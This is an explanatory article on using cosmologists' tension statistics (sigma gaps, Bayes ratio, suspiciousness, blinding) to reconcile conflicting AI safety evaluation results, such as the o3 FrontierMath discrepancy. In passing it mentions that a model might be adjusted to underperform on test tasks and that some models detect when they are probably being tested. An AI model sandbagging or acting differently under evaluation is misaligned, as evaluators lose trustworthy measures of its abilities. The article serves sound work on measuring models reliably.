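# Reconciling contradictory AI safety evaluations with methods from cosmology

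## What safety evaluations measure and how they come to disagree

An AI safety evaluation is a test that helps people judge how much harm an AI system could do or how it tends to behave. Companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can test every model on the same tasks.

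The results of safety evaluations often conflict. Two laboratories publish different numbers for what looks like the same model, or a model with an excellent exam score turns out to be little help to people doing real work. Anyone who has to act on these results needs to know whether a test was done badly, whether the two tests measured different things, or whether both tests were sound but the shared understanding of the danger is wrong.

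### The o3 discrepancy

A simple example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check, built by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a model named o3. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that "in aggressive test-time compute settings" o3 got over 25% on FrontierMath, where the next-best model had 2%. (Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, rather than during training.) In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch ran the test itself and got a score of about 10%.

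Epoch's statement, reproduced in the trade article *Nobody's Perfect*, listed reasons that "might" explain the gap. OpenAI might have put better software around the model or allowed it more test-time compute. The problem sets also differed, with 180 problems in an early version of the benchmark and 290 in the version Epoch used. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, added that the December model was a prerelease version. OpenAI confirmed this to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a separate benchmark of visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, with less test-time compute available.

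ARC Prize had tested both versions on its own puzzles, so its figures show how much scores can vary on the same test. The preview scored 76% with a small amount of compute and 88% with a large amount. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reports that the preview made six attempts at each puzzle in the smaller run and 1,024 in the larger one. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had included three quarters of the ARC puzzle dataset in the preview's training.

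The change of problems probably does not explain all of the FrontierMath gap. By a rough calculation, which comes from neither organisation, a score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set contained the earlier one, which is likely though Epoch's statement leaves it open, a model that solved those 45 and none of the 110 added problems would still score 15.5%. The remaining drop to 10% would have to come from the model, the software or the computing budget, and nobody has published a measurement of how much each contributed.

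Some observers suspected that OpenAI might have trained on the benchmark's answers, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, apart from a 50-problem holdout set that was still in preparation. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported accurately but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" before a test on the holdout. Glazer also noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, so the low score had been public from the start, even though people remembered the high one.

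FrontierMath scores have since passed both numbers, reaching 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models hardly moved. So OpenAI and Epoch had both graded o3 against a partly faulty answer key, and comparing their two results would never have revealed it.

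### The vocabulary of a test

Safety evaluations measure dangerous capabilities and alignment rather than skills such as mathematics, which are not dangerous in themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through work with a pathogen. An alignment evaluation tests how a system tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users even when it could be honest. Results of one kind are a poor guide to the other, since a very capable model may behave well and a weak one may lie.

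Every test has a target quantity: the exact thing its designers want to estimate, for a stated system, task, user and condition. "o3's score on FrontierMath" is too loose to count as one. "The share of these 290 problems that the released o3 solves with Epoch's tools and token limit" would do. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch's present rules cut a model off at one million of them per problem and force it to submit an answer after 660,000.)

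Most disagreements over capability scores are about elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing power and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons to do more than test the model as supplied. First, a thief or an employee might modify it, and so might anyone else if the company publishes its weights. Second, even if nobody can modify it, the many users of a popular model will try many tricks, and testers cannot be sure of having found the best one. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation therefore depends on whom they are worried about.

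A large part of elicitation is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch finding that changing the scaffold alone moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests models on repairing real software bugs. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one connecting layer between model and test and 99% with another, according to ARC Prize results quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

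The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. How missing answers are graded can change the score substantially. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its highest reasoning setting, the model returned only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the other 63 count as failures, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize noticed that the answers returned earlier were more accurate, which biased the sample of 37 in the model's favor, and it kept the result off its leaderboard.

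Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from "contextual" evaluations, which examine what happens when somebody uses the model. The usual contextual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources alone. Uplift can mean that more people are able to cause harm, or that skilled people are able to cause greater harm.

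Every safety test relies on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and which step is the bottleneck. Evaluators usually test a proxy for one of these steps rather than the harm itself, and the threat model is their reason for believing that the proxy matters.

### From score to decision

Take a worry about biological weapons. The reasoning that leads from a test to an action has four stages:

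1. Raw score: the model answers 80% of a set of questions on laboratory protocols correctly.
2. Claim about the system: the model can help a user whose experiment has failed.
3. Claim about risk: with the model, a novice is substantially more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen.
4. Decision: the company withholds the model, or releases it with stronger safeguards.

Two reports can differ at any of these. Raw scores can differ simply because labs run different versions of a test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Anthropic has run SWE-bench Verified on the whole dataset and OpenAI on a subset of 477 tasks, so their published figures were never comparable. Scores can also change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that the score listed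 for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That may be so, but a reader who copied the score at half past two would have recorded a different number from one who copied it at half past five.

Whether a score supports a claim about the system depends on construct validity, that is, whether the test measures the thing in its name. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half were meant to test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, and only half came with a justification that they measured what they should. Thirty-eight percent reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes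 it more likely that a model has already seen the answers. If two benchmarks both claim to measure harmlessness and neither defines it, their developers can disagree about whether a model is harmless without either being wrong.

Batalis (2026) gives a similar example in *What Did We Actually Measure?*. A model that can spot errors planted in published protocols may be no use to someone whose own experiment has failed. The two skills overlap, but evidence of the first is not direct evidence of the second. Batalis likens the difference to that between naming the capital of Laos unaided and picking Vientiane from a list where the other options are London, Paris and Rome.

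Estimating risk from a model's abilities requires facts about the world outside the model. CSET points out that showing a model can supply a piece of information does not show how easily someone could find it online. It also cites a study of biological attack planning in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. Carrying out an attack also takes more than a good plan. Two evaluators could accept the same 80% figure and still reach opposite conclusions about the danger, because one thinks novices fail for lack of information and the other thinks they fail at the laboratory work.

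Decisions also depend on values. Better testing will not settle disagreements between people who agree about the risk but differ over how much risk is tolerable, how harmful a delay would be, or whether defenders would gain more from the model than attackers.

### Four explanations of a conflict

When two results seem to clash, the first thing to check is whether they measure the same quantity. They contradict each other only if the two claims cannot both be true once each is written out in full, with the system, task, user and condition. The two claims about o3 can both be true. A prerelease model with a large computing budget solved over 25% of one set of problems, and the released model, under Epoch's conditions, solved 10% of another. They seemed to contradict each other when people shortened both to "o3's score". Which result matters depends on the threat model. The 10% is closer to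 what a customer could do, while the 25% was the relevant figure for anyone worried about what OpenAI's own staff could do with the model in December 2024.

Chance is another possible explanation. Statistical error, the uncertainty from limited sampling, shrinks as testers add questions or runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of one OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, under different prompts and sampling settings. The averages ran from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. By a simple calculation, chance in which questions are included typically moves a score in that range by about three points either way. The same calculation gives roughly three points for OpenAI's 180 FrontierMath problems and two for Epoch's 290, so chance is a poor explanation for a gap of fifteen. Bean and colleagues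 found statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

The faulty FrontierMath answer key was a systematic error, a bias in the instrument or procedure that more data of the same kind do not remove. Engineers at Anthropic found another in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If the testing software enforces its memory limit too strictly, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and repeating the test does not remove this bias. Leaked questions have the opposite effect, raising scores. However, Epoch AI found that most of the GPQA scores developers reported closely matched those from its own standardised runs, and it concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

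The last explanation is a false assumption in the threat model. Suppose a model beats specialists on written questions about laboratory work, but novices who use it perform no better in the lab than novices who don't. Both tests may be sound, since they measure different quantities. The results conflict only if we assume that novices are held back by missing knowledge, and so expect the first result to predict the second. If they actually lack manual skill, regrading the tests won't reconcile the results, and the assumption needs to be corrected.

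Cosmologists face a similar problem in measuring how fast the universe is expanding. They can measure the rate from the distances and speeds of fairly near galaxies. They can also calculate it from the oldest light in the sky, but this requires the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, which describes a universe with cold dark matter and constant dark energy. The two answers disagree. Either measurement might contain an error, or the model that connects them might be wrong. Because a fault in the model would be a major discovery, cosmologists have worked hard to tell these cases apart. They state how large a disagreement is relative to the uncertainties and look for errors with independent instruments. Some teams also practise blinding, hiding the result from themselves until they have finalized the method.

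The comparison is limited because cosmologists measure one universe that stays the same between measurements, whereas a company can replace a model within months and some models detect that they are probably being tested. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the cosmologists' statistics to AI evaluations.

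## How cosmologists measure the size of a disagreement

Two good measurements of the same quantity rarely match exactly, so cosmologists compare the gap with the uncertainties. The simplest method divides the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty:

N = |x_A − x_B| / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

Here x_A and x_B are the two results, and σ_A and σ_B are their standard errors, the typical size of the error in each. The errors are added as squares because independent errors sometimes cancel, so the combined error is smaller than their plain sum. Cosmologists quote N as a number of "sigmas". For example, *Assessing tension metrics with Dark Energy Survey and Planck data* (Lemos, Raveri and colleagues, 2020) calculates that two measurements of how clumpy matter is, 0.832 ± 0.013 and 0.782 ± 0.022, are 2.0σ apart.

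If both measurements are sound and their errors follow a bell curve, chance produces a gap of more than 1σ about 32% of the time, more than 2σ about 5% of the time and more than 3σ about 0.3% of the time. Because these percentages assume that both measurements are sound, a 2σ gap does not mean there is a 95% chance that something is wrong. That chance also depends on how plausible a fault was to begin with.

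The formula assumes that the error estimates are complete, and N comes out too large if a team has overlooked a source of error. It also assumes that the errors are independent. If they are correlated, the denominator becomes √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B), where ρ is the correlation between them. For example, two telescopes that observe the same patch of sky share some of its random fluctuations. A shared fluctuation moves both results in the same direction, so it cannot explain why they differ, which makes any gap between them more significant.

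### Comparing several quantities at once

Most cosmological experiments measure several quantities together, and comparing these one at a time can hide a conflict. Suppose one experiment finds x = 0 ± 1 and y = 0 ± 1, but measures their sum much more precisely, as 0 ± 0.1. Another finds x = 1 ± 0.3 and y = 1 ± 0.3, with independent errors. The two experiments differ by just under 1σ on both x and y, but their sums, 0 and 2, differ by 4.6σ.

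To catch such cases, cosmologists replace N with χ² (chi-squared), which adds up the squared gaps in units of their combined errors and allows for correlations. With one quantity, χ² equals N². With d quantities, chance alone gives a χ² of about d, so the more quantities are compared, the larger χ² must be to suggest a real disagreement.

Comparing more quantities can make a real conflict look less significant. A 3σ gap in one quantity gives a χ² of 9. Adding five quantities on which the experiments differ by about as much as chance would produce raises χ² to about 14, which for six quantities corresponds to only 2.2σ. The 3σ figure is right for someone who had a reason in advance to look at that one quantity, and the 2.2σ figure is right for someone asking whether the experiments agree overall.

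### The Bayes ratio

Cosmologists often use a different kind of measure that starts from the evidence, written Z. This is the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over all the values its parameters could take. The weights in the average come from the prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the data came in. For two datasets A and B, the Bayes ratio is

R = Z_AB / (Z_A Z_B)

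One set of parameter values has to account for both datasets in the numerator, while each dataset can have its own values in the denominator. R is also the factor by which learning B raises or lowers the probability of A, so a value well above 1 indicates agreement and one well below 1 indicates tension.

The difficulty is that R depends on the prior. Take two results 3 units apart, each with a standard error of 1. The simple rule puts them 2.1σ apart. Now choose a flat prior of width W, which treats every value in a range W units wide as equally plausible. Spreading the probability over W units puts a factor of 1/W into each evidence. The denominator has two of these factors and the numerator has one, so R grows in proportion to W:

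R = W × exp(−χ²/2) / √(2π(σ_A² + σ_B²))

In this example χ² is 4.5 and R is about 0.03 × W. With the same data, a prior 20 units wide gives an R of about 0.6, a slight sign of tension, while a prior 400 units wide gives an R of about 12, which looks like solid agreement. Lemos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar pair of curves and the same two priors.

In *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters*, Handley and Lemos (2019) defend this behavior as correct. If you really believed that the answer could lie anywhere in a range of 400 units, two results only 3 units apart would be an impressive coincidence and should raise your confidence in both. They also point out that widening the prior can hide a disagreement but cannot create one, so they propose treating two datasets as in tension if any physically reasonable prior makes R significantly less than 1. In practice,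 however, many survey teams deliberately choose wide priors so that earlier experiments do not influence their results. The width is then chosen for convenience, which makes a statistic that scales with it hard to interpret.

### Suspiciousness

Handley and Lemos proposed a way around this. They split R into a part that depends on the width of the prior and a part that measures the mismatch:

ln S = ln R − ln I

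S is the suspiciousness and I is the information ratio. Cosmologists calculate I using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much we learn from a dataset. D is the average logarithm of (plausibility after the data / plausibility before the data), and ln I = D_A + D_B − D_AB.

For one parameter, with a flat prior and bell-shaped errors, the algebra is short:

- ln R = ln W − ½ ln(2π(σ_A² + σ_B²)) − χ²/2
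- ln I = ln W − ½ ln(2π(σ_A² + σ_B²)) − ½
- ln S = ½ − χ²/2

The prior width W cancels. With d parameters the same steps give ln S = d/2 − χ²/2. For the two results 3 units apart:

| Prior width | R | ln R | ln I | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | −0.52 | 1.23 | −1.75 |
| 400 | 12 | 2.48 | 4.23 | −1.75 |

When two experiments are sound, χ² averages d, so ln S averages zero. A strongly negative value indicates tension. A strongly positive value means that the results agree better than their errors should allow, perhaps because someone overestimated the errors. Converting ln S = −1.75 into a probability gives 3.4%, or 2.1σ, the same as the simple rule. So for a single measurement with bell-shaped uncertainty, suspiciousness adds nothing to N. It is useful when there are many parameters or when the uncertainties are not bell-shaped, although in the second case the probability is only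 a rough guide. Handley and Lemos call a probability below about 5% moderate tension and one below about 0.3% strong tension.

They then compared the Planck satellite's map of the oldest light in the sky with three other datasets. BOSS maps galaxies and measures a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe. DES, the Dark Energy Survey, measures how galaxies cluster and how matter bends their light. SH0ES uses exploding stars to measure how fast the universe is expanding now. They repeated each comparison with a wide, a medium and a narrow prior.

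| Compared with Planck | ln R (wide, medium, narrow) | Probability of a mismatch this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 6.3, 4.5, 1.3 | 43%, 55%, 77% |
| DES | 2.9, 0.5, −1.9 | 3.2%, 2.0%, 1.4% |
| SH0ES | −2.0, −2.5, −2.0 | 0.25%, 0.56%, 1.2% |

BOSS agrees with Planck and SH0ES disagrees with it, whichever prior is used. But for DES, R drops from about 20 to about 0.1 as the prior narrows, while the chance probability stays at a few percent. The DES team had relied on R and reported that their data were consistent with Planck's. Handley and Lemos concluded that the two were in moderate tension.

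Their probabilities still depend somewhat on the prior. The SH0ES probability is almost five times higher under the narrow prior than under the wide one, partly because the narrow prior changes the effective number of shared parameters. They describe this tension as strong, but the probability falls below their own 0.3% threshold only under the wide prior.

### Which measure to use

The DES collaboration then tested several measures of disagreement on simulated data. Lemos and colleagues shifted either the density of matter or its clumpiness to create artificial DES datasets that disagreed with Planck by known amounts, and checked the result each measure gave.

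Besides R and suspiciousness, they tested measures based on parameter differences. The most direct one takes a large sample of the parameter values that are plausible given each experiment's data and subtracts one sample from the other. If zero lies far out in the tail of the resulting differences, the experiments disagree. This method doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, but a severe tension leaves too few samples near zero for a reliable estimate. A related measure is how far the best estimate moves when analysts add the second dataset to the first. Eigentension compares the experiments only on combinations of parameters that the data constrain well. They also tested goodness-of-fit loss, which is how much worse the best fit becomes when both datasets have to share the same parameter values.

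All of these measures broadly agreed with each other except R. In one simulation, the planted shift was about 2.3σ before noise. The other measures put it between 2.7σ and 3.3σ, while R, read on the customary verbal scale, gave no evidence either way. Enlarging the shift by one more step raised the other measures by roughly one sigma and moved R straight to "strong tension". With the priors in these simulations, R did not fall below 1 until the tension was around 3σ.

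"Assessing tension metrics with Dark Energy Survey and Planck data" recommends starting with parameter differences if there are enough samples in the tail, and otherwise using Eigentension or the update method. It recommends goodness-of-fit loss only as a cross-check, because that measure relies on bell-shaped errors. Among the measures built on the Bayesian evidence, it favors suspiciousness and recommends R only when the prior is well justified. On the real data, the tension between DES and Planck was 2.2σ by parameter differences and 2.4σ by suspiciousness. With the 2018 Planck data, suspiciousness stayed at 2.4σ, even though the value of R counted as "substantial agreement" on its verbal scale.

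None of these measures identifies the cause of a disagreement. *Quantifying the global parameter tensions between ACT, SPT and Planck* (Handley and Lemos, 2020) lists chance, a systematic error in at least one experiment, and new physics as the possible causes. A 3σ result looks the same whether it comes from a systematic error or new physics.

### Two laboratories and one model

The same arithmetic works for AI evaluations. Imagine that one laboratory scores a model at 30% on 100 items and another scores the same model at 50% on 100 items. This is a new calculation with made-up numbers, not a published result, though the formulas are standard ones that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models. The standard error of a score p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 4.6 points for the 30% and 5.0 points for the 50%. The size of the disagreement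 depends on what else we know:

| What the laboratories did | Combined error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each used its own independent set of 100 items | 6.8 points | 2.9σ |
| Both used the same 100 items, with scores correlated at 0.5 | 4.8 points | 4.2σ |
| Each used its own items and has a 10-point elicitation uncertainty | 15.7 points | 1.3σ |

If two laboratories draw their items independently, one may get a harder set by luck, but a 20-point gap would still arise by chance only about once in 300 tries. Using the same items in both laboratories rules out that kind of luck. A correlation of 0.5 between their results means that the model solves about 26 items in both laboratories, 24 only in the higher-scoring one, 4 only in the lower-scoring one and 46 in neither. A split of 24 to 4 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

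In the last row, a 10-point elicitation uncertainty means that competent evaluators making different but defensible choices would get scores that typically vary by 10 points around the average. This is plausible, since changing the scaffold alone could move GPT-5's score by about that much. A gap of 1.3σ or more occurs by chance about one time in five, so it would need no special explanation.

The 4.2σ difference shows that the two laboratories' procedures really do give different scores on these items. The laboratories may still agree about the model's ability, because neither procedure measures it precisely, and the difference is only 1.3σ once that imprecision is included. A company checking whether it has reproduced a rival's test should use the 4.2σ figure, and a regulator who wants to know what the model can do should use the 1.3σ figure.

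A large enough elicitation uncertainty can explain away any disagreement. Evaluators should therefore measure this uncertainty by running several scaffolds and prompts, and settle on a figure before they compare results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated one part of it for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold typically shifted a model's score relative to other models by 3.5 points. Using 3.5 points instead of 10 in the example gives a gap of 2.4σ.

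Elicitation errors also mostly lower scores. A poor prompt or a small computing budget can easily push a score well below what a model can do, but good elicitation can't push it above that limit without cheating or a faulty grader. The formula treats errors in both directions alike. If the goal is to measure the model's best performance, the 50% is evidence that the laboratory with the lower score under-elicited the model, and averaging the two scores to get 40% would be a mistake.

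If both laboratories use the same faulty answer key, as OpenAI and Epoch did with FrontierMath, the error mostly cancels out in the difference between their results, so N doesn't reflect it.

Evaluators can choose a prior for the Bayes ratio more easily than cosmologists can, because a score has to lie between 0% and 100%. With a flat prior over that range, R is about 0.08 for the independent items and about 1.1 once the elicitation uncertainty is included. R still depends on the prior, though less than in cosmology. An evaluator with good reason to expect a score between 20% and 60% would use a narrower prior and get a lower R.

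### Large gaps by chance

These calculations assume that someone chose the comparison before seeing the results. People usually notice a disagreement because it is large, so a difference of that size is more likely to arise by chance than the calculations imply. Suppose two laboratories each test ten models on ten benchmarks, and someone compares all 100 pairs of scores. Even if both laboratories measure the same things and their error bars are correct, four or five pairs should differ by more than 2σ. If the comparisons are independent, there is a 24% chance that at least one pair will differ by more than 3σ.

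Apparent disagreements become much more common if the error bars are too small. Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been in two applications, one of them a safety benchmark. If error bars are half their proper size and nothing else is wrong, about 32 of the 100 pairs will appear to differ by more than 2σ and about 13 by more than 3σ.

A simple remedy is to make the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 comparisons at 5%, each one has to pass a threshold of 0.05%, or about 3.5σ. The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores for o3 is about 4σ by the simple rule, so it would pass, but the 2.9σ gap in the example above would not if someone had picked it out of 100 comparisons.

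Searching for the largest difference within a single comparison can exaggerate a disagreement. Handley and Lemos compared Planck with ACT, a telescope in Chile that observes the same ancient light, and found an overall tension of 2.6σ across six parameters. On the combination of parameters where the two disagreed most, the gap was 4.15σ. But even two experiments that agree will typically differ by about 2.4σ on their worst combination of six parameters. An evaluator who searches subtasks, prompts and grading rules for the largest difference between two laboratories can exaggerate their disagreement in the same way.

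Selection can also raise a developer's published score. Messing cites an earlier finding that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and published only the top score. The best of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard deviations above their true level by luck alone. On a sample of 4,676 matches, Messing estimated the expected boost at 45 points on the leaderboard's rating scale, enough to swap the ranks of neighboring models. An independent tester who later ran the chosen variant would probably get a lower score, and the two results would be in tension even though both tests were run properly.

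### Error bars for evaluations

All of this depends on knowing the uncertainties, which many evaluation reports omit or get wrong. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends, among other things, using clustered standard errors when items come in related groups. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so the questions are not independent. On the reading benchmark DROP, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one. In the two-laboratory example, suppose that each set of 100 items consisted of 20 scenarios, each in five nearly identical versions. In the worst case, each laboratory would have only 20 independent items, and the 2.9σ gap would shrink to 1.3σ.

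Miller also recommends comparing models question by question when they have answered the same ones. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so taking the difference on each question removes much of the noise, just as sharing the items did for the two laboratories. Miller then shows how to calculate in advance whether a test is large enough. Under reasonable assumptions, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. A test with 198 questions, the size of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points or more if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points or more if it answers ten times.

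Adding more questions doesn't reduce errors that come from the procedure. Messing examined this with AILuminate, a benchmark that uses AI models to grade whether chatbot responses cross safety lines. Across 141 responses, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between graders about particular responses added another 17%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Averaging over several graders would therefore reduce the error far more than rewording the prompt. In another test, on Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, which was less often than with 100 matches. The extra data narrowed the intervals around an answer that was slightly off.

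The size of the error bar also depends on what the score represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its summary of this work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two laboratories' error bars are therefore comparable only if both refer to the same kind of accuracy.

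Keller and colleagues favor hierarchical models, which estimate the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a version at the UK AI Security Institute for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Their method uses results from related tests to adjust each estimate, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another. This pulls extreme results towards the average, and Luettgau and colleagues argue that it removes the need for a separate correction for multiple comparisons. However, the method requires more assumptions. If an unusual score reflects a real and dangerous specialized ability, a model that treats the tests as similar will underestimate that ability.

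Luettgau and colleagues also consider a developer whose safety policy sets a danger threshold at 25% on some benchmark. Treating a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky makes little sense when the uncertainty is several points. They suggest basing the decision on the probability that the true value is above the threshold.

Most of these methods are decades old, including the paired and clustered comparisons and corrections for multiple tests that the software package *evalci* (2026) applies to evaluation data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so if the method finds one, the method is at fault. Before two laboratories argue about a model, each could run its test twice and check that its own results agree.

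Official guidance has begun to include some of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government institutes, advises outside evaluators to report uncertainties, run several trials per item and calculate how many items they need. It also advises them to check their results against the developer's and investigate "substantial discrepancies". That passage gives no number for "substantial", but a threshold in sigmas would provide one.

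The same guidance recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting the score on another, since tuning on the final items inflates the result. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point. This avoids the inflation but makes the final score less precise. If each laboratory in the example set aside 75 of its 100 items for tuning, it would have 25 left for the final score, and the same gap between 30% and 50% would be only 1.5σ.

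## Two disagreements in cosmology and what became of them

Once cosmologists have shown that two results disagree by more than chance would allow, they still have to find the cause. For about a decade they have been doing this with measurements of how clumpy matter is and how fast the universe is expanding. One survey's measurement of clumpiness disagreed with the standard model, but the disagreement largely went away, mainly because the survey's team got better at estimating the distances of galaxies. Another survey still gives a low value for clumpiness. The disagreement over the expansion rate has remained after every check so far.

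### How surveys measure clumpiness

Gravity has been pulling matter into clumps ever since the early universe, when matter was almost uniform. Cosmologists describe how far this has gone with a number called S8:

S8 = σ8 × √(Ωm / 0.3)

Here Ωm is the fraction of the universe's energy that is in matter, and σ8 is the typical variation in density between spheres about 40 million light-years in radius. (σ8 is different from the sigmas that measure a disagreement.) Cosmologists combine the two numbers because surveys have trouble separating their effects. A large amount of weakly clumped matter can bend light about as much as a smaller amount of strongly clumped matter.

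The surveys rely on weak gravitational lensing. Matter between us and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light and slightly stretches its image. Nobody can measure this stretching from a single galaxy, because its original shape is unknown. But light from galaxies close together on the sky passes through the same clumps of matter, so their images tend to stretch in the same direction. A survey team measures the shapes of tens of millions of galaxies, calculates how strongly pairs line up at different separations, and finds the value of S8 that best fits the pattern.

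The team also has to know how far away the galaxies are, because the same clump distorts a distant galaxy more than a nearby one. The best guide is redshift, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Measuring it accurately takes a spectrum, and spectra for tens of millions of faint galaxies would need far too much telescope time. Teams estimate each galaxy's redshift from its brightness in a few colors, and calibrate the estimates on a smaller sample that has spectra. A team that places its galaxies too far away will expect more distortion than it sees and report an S8 that is too low.

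The expected value comes from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky. This light shows how uneven matter was about 370,000 years after the Big Bang, and the standard model predicts how much that unevenness has grown since. Data from the Planck satellite give an S8 of about 0.83.

Lensing surveys kept finding lower values of S8. In 2021 the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), which used a telescope in Chile, published a value of 0.759 (+0.024/−0.021) from its KiDS-1000 analysis. *Status of the S8 Tension* (Pantos and Perivolaropoulos, 2026) puts this 3.1σ below a more recent microwave-background value of 0.836, which combines data from Planck and two ground-based telescopes. That figure uses the lower error bar of each result. Using the slightly larger upper error bar of KiDS-1000 instead, which points towards the microwave-background value, reduces the gap to 2.8σ.

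Almost every other lensing survey of the period also measured a low value, which made chance a poor explanation. Theorists proposed changes to gravity, dark matter that decays, and dark energy that interacts with dark matter. But the surveys all depended on estimated redshifts and on similar models of how galaxies behave, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

### The search for errors in KiDS

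The final KiDS analysis, *KiDS-Legacy* (Wright, Stölzner and colleagues, 2025), covered more sky and more distant galaxies. It gave an S8 of 0.815 (+0.016/−0.021), which agrees with Planck to within 0.76σ. The published gap of 0.73σ is for Σ8, which uses a slightly different power of Ωm than S8 and which this survey measures more precisely.

A result that moves towards the expected answer deserves suspicion, because researchers may stop looking for errors once they get the number they hoped for. The KiDS team guarded against this with blinding, handled by an outside coordinator, Matthias Bartelmann. The team worked with three versions of its catalog of galaxy shapes, one real and two with artificial changes that moved S8 by up to 2σ. The real version was equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value of S8. The team analyzed all three versions, settled its methods and wrote most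 of the paper with all three sets of results. It wrote the discussion and conclusions only after learning which catalog was real.

Blinding prevented the team from directly comparing galaxy shapes in the new catalog with those in older ones, because the comparison might have revealed which version was real. Wright and colleagues write that the scheme "acted to hamper the diagnosis of subtle systematic effects". It also could not hide the KiDS-1000 result, which was already public when the team made its choices for the final analysis.

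While still blind, the team ran a null test, which checks that a quantity expected to be zero is zero. Lensing stretches images around clumps of matter, but at this precision it should produce no detectable swirling patterns, called B-modes. Any B-modes are therefore a sign of a fault in the data, and the first version of the catalog had many. The team traced them to parts of the sky where the measured positions of objects varied too much between exposures, and cut out 46.6 square degrees containing about 4% of the galaxies. After the cut, chance alone would produce B-modes as strong as the remaining ones about 4% of the time, which is above the team's 1% threshold for passing.

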